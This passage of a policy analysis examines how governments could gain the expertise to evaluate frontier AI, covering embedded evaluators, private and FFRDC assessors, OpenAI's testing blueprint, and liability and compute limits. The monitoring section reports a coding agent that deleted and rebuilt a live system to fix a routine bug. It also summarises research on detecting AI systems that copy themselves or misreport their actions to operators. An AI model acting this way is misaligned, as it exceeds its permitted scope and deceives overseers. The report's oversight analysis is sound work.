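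The contributors' notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, show experts moving to both developers and government. One author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential summaries. None of these moves suggests misconduct, but a regulator that refused to deal with anyone connected to a developer would have few experts to consult.

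Developers could also lend staff to the government. An engineer on a one-year loan could teach officials to recognise a weak test, but might hesitate to embarrass colleagues they would soon rejoin. Alternatively, an official could spend six months on a developer's testing team. They would learn by watching, as the Glasgow physicists did with Checkhov, and would have a government job to return to. But the developer might withhold its most valuable secrets or offer the official a permanent job.

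The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before internal use as well as before release. If each of five developers had four evaluators, at $1 million a year per evaluator, the total would be $20 million a year, which is twice the US centre's current budget but a small fraction of what developers spend.

The larger drawback may be a loss of independence. Tacit knowledge passes mainly through long contact, which also produces friendships, shared assumptions and job offers. A regulator that keeps its distance avoids much of this, but its staff have to learn from documents and formal meetings.

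The usual compromise is to rotate inspectors, which wastes some of the knowledge they have gained. If a regulator moved its AI inspectors every 18 months, many would leave their posts just as they became useful. Seven-year postings, like those of American nuclear inspectors, would again put their independence at risk.

A regulator could instead have inspectors inside the company explain what they had found to reviewers who had never worked there, and leave the decision to the reviewers. The original problem would recur, because the inspectors would have to convey their tacit knowledge to the reviewers. It should be easier to solve inside one organisation, where colleagues can talk at length and have less reason to hide anything. The reviewers would still need to run some tests of their own in case an inspector had become too sympathetic to the company.

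Governments could also monitor AI systems without the developers' help. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about detecting systems that have escaped human control. Monitors could study conversations that users share publicly, look for internet records of a system copying itself, and compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions. This would cover the period after release, which laboratory tests miss. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business chose to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

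Monitors who rely on public evidence would have little reason to please a developer, especially if they were funded from outside the industry, as Bollinger and colleagues recommend. But they would know much less than an inspector. Bollinger and colleagues concede that public evidence alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records are private.

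### Private assessors

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would also rely on independent organisations, whereas government staff would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act. The office of Rep. Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the Great American AI Act, argues in a document on the bill (2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

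Khan replies that a pool of qualified auditors does not meaningfully exist yet, and she questions the need for one. The US government uses private assessors for cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner and would be closer to the classified information that some tests require. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testers may make sense if the number of model versions and internal systems grows.

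Another problem is that assessors may depend on developers for their income. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let developers pay their own assessors as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but the assessor would still hope for repeat business. An assessor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one of them leaves. A regulator could remove most of this pressure by choosing the assessor and collecting the fee itself.

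Anthropic's draft would also let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". This limit would increase the expertise the government needs, because officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent instead of requiring the developer to show that it was not.

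In 2026, California's legislature tried to make private assessors more trustworthy by passing one bill for designating qualified assessors and another setting independence standards for AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that OpenAI supported both. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute help define the requirements and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them.

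Private companies also help write the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI published through a partnership with the US centre. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a test from an outside company may still be linked to a developer.

### Publicly funded research centres

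In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a different kind of assessor to provide an outside check on the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who both sets and applies the classified standard under Executive Order 14409.

The Defense Department would appoint existing federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and other private organisations run these centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The plan's suggested assessors include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. An assessor would examine the evidence and report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision.

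Suppose a model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks in the NSA's test, which put it below the classified threshold. A research centre might repeat the test with better tools, find that the model could break into 12 networks, and report that the threshold or the first test was wrong. The NSA could still overrule the centre, but it would know about the second result when it did.

The plan's main advantage is that the assessors would not depend on developers for money. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would have no stake in whether a particular model counted as dangerous. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts, technical staff and secure buildings.

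The centres would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pay for much of their other work. The centres may also lack experience with frontier models. According to the Federation's own laboratory proposal, existing centres don't do the comprehensive evaluation that the Commerce Department needs, and the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence. This matters less for a plan limited to hacking, which several of the centres know well, than for a review of every serious risk.

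Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also consult the security agencies and publish the qualifications needed to become a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. Outsiders could then judge whether the government had applied its own criteria, which requires much less expertise than judging a model.

The Federation's plan would partly address concerns about political favouritism. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* complains that the administration restricted exports of an Anthropic model but treated a similarly capable OpenAI model very differently, and did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions. But the assessors' reports on classified tests would presumably stay secret too. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes a legal challenge over how little the agencies have revealed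 about their testing, and the plan would not fully resolve that complaint.

In its laboratory proposal, the Federation also argues for a new research centre under the Commerce Department that could pay competitive salaries. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For comparison, the Software Engineering Institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, so existing institutions would have to cope with several generations of models before a new centre was ready.

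### OpenAI's plan for tests that can't block a release

The framework Khan examines is OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. The company published it in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (OpenAI, 2026).

Congress would first give the US centre permanent legal status and more money. Once the centre had enough experts and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models before release:

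1. The centre would test the model's abilities and safeguards, and recommend changes.
2. The developer would decide whether to release the model.
3. It would publish the centre's findings and explain how it had responded.
4. If the centre missed a legal deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The centre would get regular access to every leading model, so its staff would gain information and practice. They could not mistakenly keep a safe model off the market, which is an advantage while they are still learning. Khan also sees some value in not giving one government body control over releases.

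But she describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A developer that disagreed with a warning could release the model anyway. It might face bad publicity and lawsuits afterward, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

The deadline makes this worse. Suppose the centre has three teams, each test takes one team four weeks, and the deadline is also four weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, two models will be released untested. A developer with a worrying model would have a reason to submit it in a busy week. Khan suggests a limited extension when the centre runs late, which would make the two developers wait instead of exposing the public to untested models. If the centre were chronically understaffed, extensions could lead to a long queue, so Congress would have to fund it properly with or without them.

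Khan also worries about the centre developing its tests with the companies. The centre needs their knowledge, but whoever decides which scores count as dangerous has great influence over the whole system. She recommends that the centre publish its methods, let independent experts check them, and keep the final say over their content.

The framework would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before the federal tests were ready, California's disclosure requirements could end with no working replacement.

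OpenAI's framework was still a proposal in September, when Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". All three bills before Congress in December would let the government block a model, and none would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

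### Sharing the work

National institutes could specialise, with one concentrating on hacking and another on biology. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests dividing work in this way, as well as lending experts and sharing tools. Dividing the work would be cheaper than having ten countries compete for the same specialists to run similar tests.

The article also identifies obstacles: test results may contain commercial or national secrets, and institutes differ in their legal powers and levels of skill. The White House's request in September 2026 showed that even close allies can lose access to models. Institutes can still share software and methods without sharing the models. But if they all use the same methods, they may all miss the same danger. A government that relies on a foreign institute's result also still needs someone who can judge it.

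AI tools could save much more labour. Suppose a developer hands over a million transcripts, 100 of which show something important. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 40 years of working time. A tool that caught 90% of the important transcripts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would leave about 10,100 to read, which would take roughly five months.

The reviewer would still miss ten important transcripts, and someone would have to decide what the tool should look for. The best tools also come from the developers, so a model might share the blind spots of the system under review. Reviewers can reduce these risks by using models from rival companies and planting known problems to see whether the tools find them. Tools are most useful for work that people can check, such as rerunning an experiment. TASTE's results suggest more caution about letting a model decide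 whether a safety argument is convincing.

### Relying less on experts

A government could also choose laws that require less judgement from its officials, such as rules requiring developers to isolate models during dangerous tests, keep complete logs, and report every unauthorised intrusion. Checking whether developers follow these rules is much easier than deciding whether a model is trustworthy. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. Writing good standards would still take expertise, and a developer could follow every rule while missing a new danger.

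Liability shifts more of the judgement to the developer. If a company must pay for the harm its models cause, it has a reason to use its own experts to prevent that harm, even if no official understands the details. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Another House proposal would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

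Legal liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers would need experts to estimate the risk. Courts would need experts too. If liability depends on negligence, a judge has to decide whether the developer's tests were reasonable. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, avoids that question, but the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

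A government could also limit development itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the US centre require limits on how fast a company's models improve, or on the inputs to their development. Officials can measure computing power, one such input, fairly easily, but improvement is much harder to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic showed.

A limit on computing power would give regulators time to hire and learn, and they would not need to understand a developer's safety case to enforce it. But it could delay useful medicines and security tools, give an advantage to countries without a limit, and lose its effect as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. Officials would also need expert advice to set the limit sensibly and to decide when they could safely raise it.
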